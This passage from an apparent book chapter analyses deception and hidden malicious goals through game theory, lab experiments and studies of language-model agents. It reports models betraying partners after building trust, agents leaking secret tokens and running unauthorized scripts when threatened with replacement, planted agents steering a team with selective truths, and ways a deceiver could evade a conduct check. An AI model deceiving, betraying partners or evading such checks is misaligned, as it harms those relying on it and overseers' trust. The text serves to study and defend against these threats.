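In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published models in which a slight doubt about one player's type changes how everyone plays. The example of a sane firm that starts a price war to look crazy comes from this work. If everybody knew the firm was sane, nobody would expect it to fight in the last period, when it has no one left to impress. It would then have no reason to fight in the period before, and so on back to the first. If there is a small chance that the firm is committed to fighting, this argument fails, because a sane firm can gain by imitating a committed one.

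Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give an example in which the committed type is the well-behaved one. In each of five periods, a board fills a post. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board. An abler candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows the other policy. The abler candidate has a one-in-three chance of being committed to the board's policy. If he isn't committed, he gets 2 per period for following the board's policy, 3 for following the other, and 1 if the board passes him over.

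If the post lasted only one year, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five years, it does better by hiring the able one. Even if he is not committed, he follows the board's policy for three years to protect his reputation. In the fourth year he follows it half the time, and in the fifth he follows his own policy.

Very little doubt is enough to produce this behaviour. With five years to go, an uncommitted candidate will imitate a committed one if the board thinks there is at least a 6.25% chance that he is committed. Each additional year halves this threshold, so with eleven years to go it is about 0.1%.

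The board also benefits. If the candidate is in fact uncommitted, the board can expect about 3.9 over the five years, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. The uncommitted candidate expects 10, compared with 5 if the board had known his type and never hired him. Salonen and Wiberg suggest that good pay can keep an able revolutionary quiet for a very long time without changing his ideology. However, every year in this example counts equally. With stakes like those in the trust example, the board could lose more from one betrayal than it had gained in all the earlier years.

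### Targets that reason from averages

These models assume that targets work out how an enemy would time its betrayal. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) instead assumes that targets know how others behave on average, but not how that behaviour varies with the situation, and that they adopt the simplest theory that fits the average. A deceiver can then choose its actions so that this theory leads the target to the wrong conclusion.

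Suppose the target in the trust example has heard that enemies betray their partners half the time. That is true on average over many rounds, but enemies never betray in the first two. If the target assumes a 50% chance of betrayal in every round, it will think that only a quarter of enemies would have cooperated twice. Applying Bayes' rule correctly to that figure, it raises its estimate that the other player is a friend from 90% to 97.3%. It will then risk a loss of up to 360, when it should risk no more than 90.

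Ettinger and Jehiel connect this mistake with what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character rather than their circumstances. The target attributes early cooperation to a friendly character, when the agent cooperated because little was at stake. The theory depends on which situations a target groups together, and it usually takes this grouping as given. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, lists explaining the grouping among the next steps for research.

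### The experiment

Ettinger and Jehiel tested the theory on 417 people, mostly Paris undergraduates, in sessions held between 2007 and 2019. In each of 20 rounds, a sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. A receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1 and earned more the closer it was to the truth. Human senders earned whatever the receiver lost through error. One sender in five was a computer program that always told the truth. The receiver learned the true number after every round, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

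Receivers knew about the truthful programs and that human senders lied in half their messages on average. The researchers ensured this average by giving each human sender a quota of 9, 10 or 11 lies. In the standard version, they did not tell receivers what the senders wanted.

One tactic was to tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. If everyone were fully rational, human senders would use it about 14% of the time, and it would earn no more than lying earlier. But they used it 28% of the time, and over the first five rounds it earned them 361 points on average, compared with 292 for senders who lied sooner.

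Most receivers did not anticipate the lie. After four truthful messages, 57% trusted the sender at least as much in the key round as in the round before. Only 24% grew steadily more trusting and then became more cautious in the key round. This cautious group earned more over the first five rounds, an expected 695 points against 615. On average, receivers acted as if the chance of a lie in the key round were about 29%, but they were slightly more likely to have met a human using the tactic (22% of pairings) than a truthful program (20%).

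The researchers found that the results fit a population in which a quarter of the players are rational and the rest reason from averages. They chose that quarter to match how often senders used the tactic, so the match on the senders' side is not evidence for the theory. It is more impressive that the same figure also fits the share of cautious receivers and the results of most other versions of the game:

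| Version | Use of the tactic | Prediction if all players are rational | Cautious receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 14% | 24% |
| Key round counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| One sender in ten is a truthful program | 25% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Receivers know what senders want | 19% | 14% | 25% |
| Game ends after the key round | 5% | 14% | 18% |

The fourth version is the closest to a direct test of hiding a malicious goal, because it changed only whether receivers knew how senders earned their money. Senders used the tactic less often, but in the first two games it still earned them 375 and 386 points, compared with 298 and 257 for other tactics. From the third game on, it no longer had a significant advantage, which suggests that knowing the senders' goal helped receivers mostly after they had some experience.

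Experience also mattered when the goal was hidden. In the last two games of the standard version, 30% of receivers who had already encountered the tactic were cautious, compared with 3% of those who had not. The samples are small, but the figures suggest that a deceiver does best with new partners, who may know the general statistics but have never seen a trusted sender turn on them.

The experiment gave receivers the kind of average that, according to the theory, misleads them. Outside the laboratory, a target may have no average to go on, or may have heard stories about betrayals that came at the worst moment. The results are therefore better evidence that people misuse averages than that they usually rely on them.

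### Betrayal by language-model agents

Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, studied betrayal by language models in a wide range of games. Their system, also called Fig, takes a description of a behaviour and builds or modifies text games so that the behaviour is useful but not necessary. They define betrayal as gaining an advantage by breaking an agreement, a promise or a settled expectation of cooperation with a partner. One family of scenarios, based on games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, closely resembles Sobel's model. A trusting partner relies on an explicit promise, and the model under test can build credibility before secretly breaking its word in a later round.

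Five models played 38 betrayal scenarios three times each, with instructions to play to win. They attempted betrayal in 49.7% of the games that could be scored (95% confidence interval 39.2% to 60.6%), and at least one model did so in 31 of the 38 scenarios. The models differed more on betrayal than on any of the other five behaviours in the study. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it 34.8 percentage points more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

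Gu and colleagues designed the scenarios to make betrayal attractive, so the 49.7% does not measure how often these models would betray a partner in ordinary use. Only eight scenarios had a matching version without the changes meant to encourage betrayal. Attempts were 9.4 percentage points more common with the changes, but the confidence interval runs from −15.2 to 31.9, so the changes may have had no effect. Another language model scored the games, and it agreed with human reviewers in 49 of 57 cases in a check covering all six behaviours.

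One of the study's deception scenarios shows more clearly that models respond to the value of trust. In a five-round game, players decided how much to pay into a pot that benefited everyone. Gu and colleagues gave the model a reason to look generous first by making the other players raise their contributions after it had made two generous payments. With this change, attempts at deceptive signalling rose from 2 games in 12 to 8 in 12, although these are small samples.

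None of this required a malicious goal. The models had instructions to win, and their partners' losses were a means to that end. A broken promise also does not prove that the earlier cooperation was deceptive, since an agent may promise sincerely and change its mind when it sees a chance to gain. Under Ward and colleagues' test of intention, the cooperation was part of a deception only if the agent cooperated in order to win trust that it meant to exploit. Attempt rates do not distinguish planned exploitation from a later change of mind. A model may also keep its word when it could gain more by breaking it. In one recorded game, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed to a two-stage trade, received its partner's concession, and then completed its own side, citing its commitment.

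### Making betrayal less profitable

A target can try to remove the benefit of waiting to betray, for example by avoiding a known end date. The uncommitted candidate in the hiring example betrays the board only when the end is near. Suppose instead that the chance of another year is always above one half. Betraying gains him 1 this year but loses him 1 in every later year, because he gives up the post, so he does best never to betray.

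Another approach is to end the relationship immediately after the most important round. In the version of Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment that did this, use of the tactic fell to 5%. The drop is hard to interpret because neither full rationality nor reasoning from averages predicts it. Senders seem to have lied at random, and a sender who tossed a coin each round would produce four truths and then a lie about 3% of the time. This version also removed the quota of lies, which may have affected the result.

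The target can also raise the stakes slowly. Sobel considered this idea, and the economist Joel Watson later developed it in work on partnerships that start small. A small first round followed by a very large one doesn't reveal an enemy, because the enemy waits for the large one. Suppose an enemy gains the full stake by betraying its partner, can do so only once, and loses a quarter of the stake whenever it helps. If the stake goes from 10 to 100, betraying now earns it 10, while helping first and betraying next round earns 100 − 2.5 = 97.5. If the stake goes from 10 to 12, waiting earns only 12 − 2.5 = 9.5, so the enemy betrays at once, when the target has little to lose.

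In this example, any increase of less than 25% per round leads the enemy to reveal itself at the start. At 20% per round, the stake takes 13 increases to get from 10 to above 100, and honest partners have to work below full scale until then. The method also works only if helping sets the enemy back or the enemy is impatient. A patient enemy that loses nothing by helping will wait for the largest round, however gradually the stakes rise. The target often doesn't control the stakes either, and Moscow, for example, could not make the war become important in small steps.

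A deposit works even if the stakes jump. Suppose the partner hands over a sum D in advance, and the target keeps it if the partner betrays it. In the trust example with a possible loss of 100, the target now expects

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (100 − D)

which is positive once D is above 10. A deposit of that size compensates the target for the risk but may not deter an enemy. If an enemy puts a weight of −1 on the target's payoff and has nothing else to gain, betrayal is worth 100 − D to it in harm done and costs it D, for a total of 100 − 2D. It will stay away if the deposit is above 50. A more spiteful enemy requires a larger deposit, but a deposit of 100 deters them all, because the target then ends up with no loss for the enemy to enjoy. A fine paid to someone else would not have this effect, since an agent that cares only about harm would accept any fine it could afford.

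All these measures depend on recognising betrayal when it happens. Sobel's receivers always learn the truth, but the crate robots' operator sees only a broken crate. In a financial markets experiment by Chloe Tergiman and Marie Claire Villeval, concern for reputation led people to switch from detectable lies to deniable ones. An enemy that can do harm deniably can betray more than once, and it may never forfeit its deposit.

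Close attention to a partner's record can also make honest partners less useful. Morris considers a financial adviser who may be honest or may be trying to unload surplus stock. Dishonest advisers recommend buying more often, so a recommendation to buy lowers an adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be right. An honest adviser who wants the client to listen next year may therefore advise against a good investment. If honest advisers care enough about their reputation, their advice conveys no information. Morris also finds that concern for reputation makes dishonest advisers less biased, and that their record helps the client identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm depends on the model's parameters.

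### Deceivers that never betray

Fear of exposure may keep a deceiver cooperative for the whole game. If the uncommitted candidate follows the board's policy until he retires, he deceives the board throughout but, like the accountant planted in the ministry, leaves his employer better off. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes deception, which depends on how the audience interprets messages, from damage, which depends on the consequences.

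The board did run a risk, because a better outside offer or an unexpected end to the job could have changed his mind. That risk is a reason to want to know his type, but it would be a poor reason to replace him with the safe candidate if the board could keep the post attractive and the end date open.

This kind of restraint is more likely in a selfish agent than in a malicious one. The candidate behaves well because he values the post. A purely malicious agent stays only for the chance to do more harm later. If the stakes never rise, every round of helping is a loss to it, so it should betray its partner immediately. It cooperates for the whole game only if it keeps expecting a better opportunity and the game ends before one comes.

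## What targets assume about other agents' goals

In the trust example, the target started with a 90% chance that its partner was a friend. Models of reputation take a starting probability like this as given, but a real agent has to work it out, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do so from behaviour alone. There are also far too many possible goals to consider them all, and a robot that tried to do so for its neighbour before every lift would never stack anything.

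Agents assume by default that a teammate wants what the team wants and that a rival wants to make money in the usual way. These assumptions are usually right, which is why a deceiver can exploit them.

### Possibilities with no probability

A default assumption can be a strong presumption or a certainty, and the difference matters once evidence arrives. For example, a teammate might assume that every robot is either sound and drops 10% of its crates, or faulty and drops 30%, and that 5% of robots are faulty. It then watches a robot drop 15 crates out of 50. That result is about 2,170 times as likely with a faulty robot as with a sound one, so the probability of a fault rises from 5% to 99%.

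The robot is actually a saboteur that drops crates as often as a faulty one. The number of drops can't reveal this, but the contents of the crates can. One crate in ten holds glass, and ten of the 15 dropped crates held glass. A worn gripper doesn't select for glass, so 15 accidental drops would include that much of it only about once in five million times. If nine in ten of a saboteur's drops are glass, the saboteur is 9⁵, or about 59,000, times as likely as a faulty robot to produce this mixture. What the teammate concludes depends on its prior:

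| Prior probability of sabotage | After counting the drops | After checking for glass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 54% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the teammate assigns even a one-in-a-million prior to the robot having a malicious goal, evidence can raise that probability. If the prior is zero, the teammate remains 99% sure that the gripper is faulty, because Bayes' rule only compares the explanations the teammate considers and does not test whether the best of them explains the evidence well. The operator then repairs a working gripper and sends the robot back to work.

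The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never giving a probability of zero to anything logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. To follow the rule, the teammate needs some idea of what a saboteur would do as well as a little probability reserved for "something else", because the broken glass can't make that hypothesis more probable unless it predicts that glass will break.

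### Hypergames

In Harsanyi's games, every player knows the full list of possible types, including unlikely ones. In 1977 the operational researcher Peter Bennett proposed hypergames for situations where players don't share such a list. In a hypergame, each player has its own version of who is playing, what they can do and what they want. Bennett and Malcolm Dando used the framework to analyse the fall of France in 1940. French planners had largely ruled out a major armoured attack through the Ardennes, so their version of the game did not include the move Germany made.

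In the warehouse, the missing element is a payoff. The two loyal robots can leave their crates within the third robot's reach, which saves time, or lock them away. Their own payoffs are:

| | Third robot helps | Third robot harms |
|---|---|---|
| Crates within reach | 10 | 2 |
| Crates locked away | 7 | 6 |

The loyal robots think that the third robot receives the same payoff as they do. If it did, it would always help, so they leave the crates within reach and expect a payoff of 10. In fact, the third robot's payoff is the negative of theirs, so it does harm and they get 2. If they had known this, they would have locked the crates away and received 6, which is 4 more than they got.

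The saboteur knows both the real game and the one its teammates think they are playing. It can solve their version to predict what they will do, then choose its best reply in the real game. A warier team might wonder what the saboteur thinks they suspect, although people and programs seldom follow such reasoning for more than a few steps.

This hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game in which the loyal robots assign zero probability to the malicious type. Because no robot has a reason to do harm in their version of the game, a bad result doesn't make them suspect malice. When they receive 2 instead of 10, they can only attribute it to a mistake.

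### The truth default

People appear to have a similar default about what others tell them. Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, holds that people normally take statements to be honest without considering that they might be lies. According to the theory, people suspect a lie only if something prompts them to, such as a motive for lying, a story that doesn't fit the facts or a warning from someone else, and they give up the default only if the prompt is strong enough.

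In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed experiments in which people judged whether statements were true. On average the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they leaned towards belief. These experiments test the theory imperfectly, because asking people to look for lies already makes them suspicious. In 2019 David Clare and Levine instead showed people honest and dishonest statements and asked only for whatever thoughts came to mind. Few mentioned honesty. In a 2002 study, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked people how they had discovered a lie in their own lives. Most had found out later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and very few from the liar's manner at the time.

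Chris Street and Daniel Richardson doubt that people believe what they hear by default. In most experiments, they note, people must answer "truth" or "lie", and when they added the option "unsure", the lean towards truth shrank. Street proposes instead that people without good clues make an informed guess. They guess "truth" because most statements are true, and would guess "lie" where lying was common. The two accounts are hard to separate in ordinary life, since people would usually trust what they hear under either one. The difference could matter a lot to a deceiver, though, because evidence can raise the low prior of someone who guesses from experience, while someone who never considers a lie behaves like the teammate with a prior of zero.

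The theory concerns statements, so applying it to goals is an inference. The inference is natural because a motive for lying is one of the main things that make people suspicious, and an agent that hides its goal also hides its motive. Suspicion of one kind of deceit also does not necessarily spread to another. Fauchard and colleagues' Werewolf players, for example, expected lies from the werewolves but rarely suspected their own allies.

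### Teammates who want what the team wants

A trained agent can acquire a default assumption about other agents' goals without anyone programming it in. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team of simulated robots to cover a map. Each robot earned a reward for entering a square that no robot had visited, and nearby robots could exchange numerical messages. Training reinforced whatever raised the team's total reward, so senders learned to send messages that helped the others, and receivers learned to act on them. Receivers never encountered a sender with a different goal during training.

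The researchers then froze the team's policy and replaced one robot with an agent that cared only about its own reward. This agent adjusted its messages whenever a change in its teammates' actions would bring it more. In a comparison, they let the selfish agent act but not send messages. Finally, they let the team resume learning with the selfish agent present. They repeated all this on a divided map and in a task in which robots had to find their way to goals. The figures are average rewards per agent, with the team's first and the selfish agent's second:

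| Task | Cooperative team only | Selfish agent sends messages | Selfish agent is silent | Team learns again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Coverage, divided map | 52.9 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Without the messages, the selfish agent earned less than its teammates in all three tasks. With the messages, it earned more than twice as much as they did, and their reward fell by about a third on the two maps and by more than two-thirds in path planning. Some results varied a lot from run to run, but the gaps on the maps are well outside that variation.

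Because the messages passed through one connected network, the selfish agent's training rule could calculate how a small change in a message would alter each teammate's next action. An outsider would have to discover this by trial and error. The agent was not malicious. Blumenkamp and Prorok note that such agents are "simply programmed to disregard other agents' rewards", which is a weight of zero on Levine's scale. It misled its teammates because it was competing with them for a limited number of unvisited squares.

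Further training largely repaired the damage, so cooperative agents learn this default from experience and can unlearn it. But the team had to train alongside the deceiver to recover, and a team that stops learning once it is in use can't recover this way. Piazza and Behzadan addressed that situation by having agents check a sender's conduct before accepting its messages.

Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) argue in the working paper *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* that the techniques researchers use to speed up cooperation also create openings for attack. Their clearest case is a method in which all agents keep a common record of what each of them probably knows. When an agent acts, the others use Bayes' rule to update the record, assuming that the agent is following an agreed policy. In one trading game, each of two players privately receives one of 12 items and says one of 12 words.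 If the agreed policy assigns a different word to each item, a single word raises the listener's probability for an item from 1 in 12 to certainty. This is very efficient when the speaker follows the policy, but a speaker who breaks it can make the listener certain of the wrong item.

Another technique, suited to large groups, has agents respond to the group's average instead of tracking every neighbour. Fujimoto and Pedersen point out that changes too small to notice in any one agent can add up. If 10,000 agents each report a measurement with a typical error of 1, honest errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.01 in the average. If an attacker shifts every report upwards by 0.1, no single report looks odd, but the average is off by ten times its usual error. However, the attacker has to control a large share of the group, since a single agent that shifted its report by 0.1 would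 move the average by only 0.00001.

Their last target is research on social dilemmas, which uses a score to sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones. They propose an attacker that earns 1 whenever its victim fails to become cooperative, and 0 otherwise. This goal is malicious in the strict sense, since the attacker is rewarded only for the victim's failure. But the attacker works by altering the victim's policy directly, which an ordinary teammate could not do.

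Fujimoto and Pedersen tested only the attack on shared beliefs. They trained players of the trading game while shifting the numbers that represented the players' beliefs in the most harmful direction, by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halfway through training, undisturbed players had reached the best policy in nearly every run, while all three disturbed groups had done so significantly less often. The shifts were large, and the attacker had full access to the players' policies. The experiment shows that cooperation depends on accurate beliefs about others, but not that a disguised teammate could corrupt those beliefs by playing the game.

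The pseudonymous author of a personal website, bigsnarfdude, planted agents in a research team of language-model agents and instructed them never to lie. They could only select true results to redirect the group, question sound findings and suggest unnecessary checks that used up the others' budgets for experiments. In one run with four agents, 91% of the information that circulated came from or passed through the one planted agent. One informal run is weak evidence, but it illustrates a tactic that could exploit trust. Good scientists also ask for more checks, so a teammate who assumes a shared goal will take the request as diligence.

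A preliminary test by the AI Alignment Foundation in 2026 gave agents a secret token and access to a message board where they could ask other agents for help. The tested agents posted the token in one of 43 runs (2%) on an ordinary help board, and in about 27 of 181 runs (15%) when the other agents made their help conditional. The difference is probably not due to chance, but with only one case on the ordinary board, the true rate there could be from below 1% to about 12%.

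It is less clear that the agents misjudged anyone's goal. An agent might post a token because it takes the others for colleagues, or because it is stuck and thinks the help is worth the risk. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told they would be replaced if they failed. This favours the second explanation, because the threat gave them more reason to finish the task but no new reason to trust the scripts. Long acquaintance may also matter. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) reports a simulation of a month of social life among thousands of language-model agents, in which agents violated privacy more often over many turns of conversation than in a single one.

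OpenAI's August 2026 account of an incident among its own agents describes them adopting goals that other agents had passed to them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is not yet clear how strong this effect is.

### Rivals who want only to profit

Competitors also make default assumptions about each other. A firm that sets its prices by trial and error assumes that its rivals want profit and set their prices in much the same way. Tang, Javed and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, show that a rival can seek profit, just as the firm assumes, while exploiting the firm's assumption about how rivals set prices.

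In their main example, two firms share 100 customers, and each unit costs $30 to make. Customers prefer firm 1. It serves all of them if the prices are equal and loses five for every dollar by which its price exceeds firm 2's:

firm 1's profit = (100 − 5 × (price 1 − price 2)) × (price 1 − 30)

firm 2's profit = 5 × (price 1 − price 2) × (price 2 − 30)

In equilibrium, firm 1 charges $43.33 and earns $889, while firm 2 charges $36.67 and earns $222. Neither firm knows these formulas. To find its best price, each moves its price slightly up and down in a regular rhythm and watches its own profit:

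price = base price + a × sin(ωt)

Here a is the small size of the movement and ω is its frequency. The firm multiplies its profit by the same wave and moves its base price in proportion to the result. If profits tend to be higher when the price is in the upper half of its movement, the base price rises. The rival's price also moves, but at a different frequency, so its effects cancel out over time. The rule therefore works only if nothing else in the market moves in time with the firm's price.

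Firm 2 breaks this condition on purpose. Once it knows firm 1's frequency, it adds a copy of firm 1's wave to its own price, multiplied by a number δ. If δ is 0.5, firm 2's price rises by 50 cents whenever firm 1 tries charging a dollar more, and fewer customers leave firm 1 than otherwise would. Starting from equilibrium, firm 1's profits are:

| Firm 1 tries charging | Firm 2 does not follow | Firm 2 follows by half |
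|---|---|---|
| $1 less | $884 | $853 |
| The same | $889 | $889 |
| $1 more | $884 | $920 |

Because of the deception, firm 1 learns that it should charge more, when it would otherwise learn that its price is right. Tang and colleagues describe this as a false belief that buyers dislike firm 2 more than they actually do. Firm 1 has no opinions about buyers, but it acts as a firm with that belief would, so it counts as holding the belief under Ward and colleagues' behavioural test.

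Firm 1 now raises its base price until the trials stop favouring an increase. Firm 2 adjusts its own base price in the normal way, and the market settles at

price 1 = (130 − 60δ) / (3 − 2δ)

price 2 = (110 − 60δ) / (3 − 2δ)

| δ | Price 1 | Price 2 | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $38.00 | $34.00 | $640 | $80 |
| 0 | $43.33 | $36.67 | $889 | $222 |
| 0.5 | $50.00 | $40.00 | $1,000 | $500 |
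| 0.75 | $56.67 | $43.33 | $889 | $889 |
| 0.79 | $58.28 | $44.14 | $828 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $70.00 | $50.00 | $0 | $2,000 |

Firm 2 can set δ without working any of this out. It picks a target profit, then raises δ slowly while it earns less than the target and lowers δ when it earns more. In a simulation with a target of $1,000, δ settled at 0.79. Tang and colleagues prove that the market settles this way under fairly general conditions, and that firm 2 can reach any positive profit in this example. The proof holds for the formulas but not for a real market, because firm 1 would have to sell a negative number of units for firm 2 to earn more than $2,000.

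For target profits between $222 and $889, the victim also gains, which the paper's 2024 preprint calls benevolent deception. At a δ of 0.5, firm 1 earns the most it can while firm 2 responds in its own interest. The deception benefits the victim firm but not the customers, who together pay $4,500 instead of $4,111. The model assumes that all 100 of them buy at any price. The preprint also models both firms deceiving each other, with targets of $1,200 and $1,800. Both reach their targets, at prices of about $70 and $56, and the customers pay $6,000. The result resembles a price-fixing cartel, except that each firm is secretly misleading the other.

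*Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extends the result to markets with many firms, where a victim can misjudge how appealing its competitors' products are and set a poor price. Some other games are immune because, whenever the victim is making its best choice, a small move by the deceiver has no effect on the victim's payoff, so the victim's trials give it no misleading information. The two-firm market is not immune under any costs or customer preferences.

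A firm can make itself harder to deceive by varying its price at random. According to *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (2025), the deceiver then has to measure the random variations as they happen, whereas it would only need to know the frequency of regular ones. This protects the firm only modestly if prices are public. The firm could also look for its own pattern of variation in its rival's prices, but the standard learning rule doesn't include this check because it doesn't consider how rivals choose their prices.

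### Malice or sharp competition

Firm 2 is selfish, since it wants to reach a profit target and is indifferent to what happens to firm 1. Its conduct is close to a familiar and legal practice, in which shops follow part of a competitor's price changes. But it is deceptive because firm 2 copies the small movements to mislead firm 1's trials, and would have no use for them if firm 1's price were fixed.

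A malicious firm might do exactly the same. At a δ of 1, firm 2 takes every customer and leaves firm 1 with nothing, so an owner who wanted to ruin firm 1 and an owner who wanted $2,000 would both choose that setting. The only clear sign of malice would be a negative δ, which makes firm 2 cut its price whenever firm 1 tries a higher one. A δ of −1 costs firm 1 $249, but it also costs firm 2 $142, which a selfish firm would not accept without some later reward. A malicious owner doesn't need to reveal its intent this way, because the profitable deception does more damage to firm 1.

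Firm 1 could therefore be right about its rival's goal and still lose everything, because it is wrong about the rival's method. The warehouse team is wrong about the goal instead, since the saboteur lifts and stacks in the usual way but for an unusual purpose. A target would need to check for both hostile goals and strange methods to detect both kinds of deceiver.

### When a default of trust is rational

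The loyal robots' payoffs give a simple test. If the chance that the third robot is a saboteur is q, leaving the crates within reach brings them on average

10 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 10 − 8q

and locking them away brings

7 × (1 − q) + 6 × q = 7 − q

Leaving the crates within reach is better as long as q is below 3/7, or about 43%. If only one in a hundred agents is a saboteur, the team should leave them there. As in the trust example, higher stakes change the answer. If sabotage would give the team a payoff of −500 instead of 2, the threshold drops to about 0.6%, and the same team should lock the crates away.

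Trying to pick out the deceivers is often worse than trusting everyone. If 5% of statements are lies, a person who believes everything is right 95% of the time. A person who tries to tell lies from truths, with the success rates that Bond and DePaulo found, would be right about 60% of the time. Better detectors have the same problem. Among 1,000 robots, ten of them saboteurs, a test that catches 80% of saboteurs but also accuses 10% of honest robots will accuse eight saboteurs and 99 honest robots. Suspicion also does measurable harm, because teams that guard against every member cooperate less well.

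None of this justifies a prior of zero for malicious goals. A team that puts the chance of sabotage at 1% and a team that has never thought of it will both leave their crates within reach, and on an ordinary day they earn the same. The difference matters when ten of 15 broken crates turn out to hold glass, because the first team is ready to treat that as evidence of sabotage. Attention is limited, and no agent can keep every conceivable goal in mind, so it makes sense to focus on the goals that could lead to the most damage.

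Some people lie far more than others. Serota, Levine and Boster surveyed about 1,000 Americans in 2010, and 60% said they had told no lies in the past day, while about 5% accounted for roughly half of all the lies. Deceivers also seek out targets who trust them and have something worth taking, so some agents meet more deceivers than others do. An agent on a help board may be right to assume that only one helper in a hundred is a thief. But if honest helpers ask for a secret token in one of every thousand conversations, and thieves ask in half of theirs, a helper who asks has an 83% chance of being a thief. The agent can therefore accept a stranger's advice about a bug and still have good reason to refuse to share the token.

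## Telling hidden malice from error and self-interest

An agent that asks for a secret token on a help board may intend to steal it, but it may also be careless, or so intent on its own task that it ignores the risk to others. Goal inference is the standard way to compare such explanations. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, calculates how likely the observed actions are under each goal, and updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule.

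### How likely an action is under each goal

An observer who expected perfect choices would rule out a goal at the first clumsy move. Goal inference therefore usually assumes that agents are only roughly rational, so that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. A common version is the softmax rule, which *ℵ-IPOMDP* uses for its agents:

P(action | goal) is proportional to exp(value of the action under that goal / T)

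The number T sets how erratic the agent is. When T is close to zero, the agent almost always picks its best action, and when T is very large it chooses almost at random.

Suppose a warehouse robot can carry glass along a smooth aisle or a rough one, where the glass may well break. The aisle that suits its goal is worth 2 more to it than the other, and T is 1. The robot takes the aisle it prefers 88% of the time and the other by mistake 12% of the time.

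| The robot wants to | Takes the rough aisle when it is shorter | Takes the rough aisle when it is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the glass | 12% | 12% |
| Save its own wheels | 88% | 12% |
| Break the glass | 88% | 88% |

An observer starts out 89% sure that the robot is loyal, 10% that it is selfish and 1% that it is malicious. The robot then takes the rough aisle on a day when that aisle is shorter. The probability of loyalty falls to 52%, while selfishness rises to 43% and malice to 4%. A selfish robot and a malicious one behave identically on days like this, so selfishness would stay ten times as likely as malice. However many such days the observer sees, the probability of malice could never rise above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

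The observer learns more by making harm take extra effort, because a selfish robot has no reason to go out of its way to break something. If someone moves the loading point so that the rough aisle is the longer route, and the robot still takes it, the probability of malice rises from 4% to 25% after one trip and to 71% after two.

These figures depend on how many mistakes the observer expects. With T at 10, a robot takes its preferred aisle only 55% of the time, and the same three trips leave the probability of malice below 2%. As with the fuse box, the test works only if the robot doesn't notice it.

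### Why most of the accused are honest

When malice is rare, even a good test flags more honest agents than malicious ones. Suppose that ten of 1,000 robots are saboteurs, and a test catches 90% of the saboteurs but also flags 10% of the honest robots. It flags 9 saboteurs and 99 honest robots, so only about 8% of the robots it flags are malicious.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one saboteur to the list. Lowering the false alarm rate would help more, but it would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% before half of the flagged robots were saboteurs.

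Repeating the test can also help. A flag multiplies the odds of malice by nine, the ratio of 90% to 10%, so a second flag would raise the probability from 8% to 45% and a third to 88%. These figures hold only if the false alarms are independent. If the test flags an honest robot because its gripper is worn, it will probably flag the same robot again tomorrow, and three flags will be little more evidence of malice than one. A different kind of test, such as checking which crates hold glass, would add more evidence than rerunning the first.

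### Checking conduct before accepting messages

An agent's most readily available model of its teammates is itself. Piazza and Behzadan built their defence against misleading messages on this idea and tested it on the map-covering task in which Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish robot had learned to mislead its team.

Each robot sends its teammates what it has observed, in a form they can read. A receiver feeds that observation into its own policy to find out what it would have done in the sender's place. If it estimates that this action and the sender's actual action are about equally good, it counts the sender's action as consistent. Trust in every teammate starts at 100% and is updated after each step. Consistent actions raise it more when the sender has a long record of them, and inconsistent ones lower it more when they have been frequent. A receiver is less likely to use messages from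 a sender it trusts less.

The robots need no extra training to check conduct. Piazza and Behzadan compared this check with a filter that learns what normal messages look like and rejects unusual ones. The two protected the team about equally well at first. The team then changed how it encoded its messages as it kept learning alongside the selfish robot. The filter stopped working because it had learned from the old messages, while the check on conduct worked as well as before.

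The check wrongly distrusted cooperative robots more often than it wrongly trusted the selfish one, and Piazza and Behzadan conclude that it leans towards distrust. This may be partly because the team had three cooperative robots and one selfish one, which left more chances for wrongful distrust. The method also assumes that all cooperative robots share a policy or can consult each other's, so it can falsely accuse honest robots that behave differently. For example, a robot that takes a detour because of a damaged wheel would look inconsistent.

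A deceiver that understands the check can get around it by choosing an action, then reporting an observation that would make that action sensible for a cooperative robot. To do this, it has to predict how the receiver will judge it.

### Depth of mentalising

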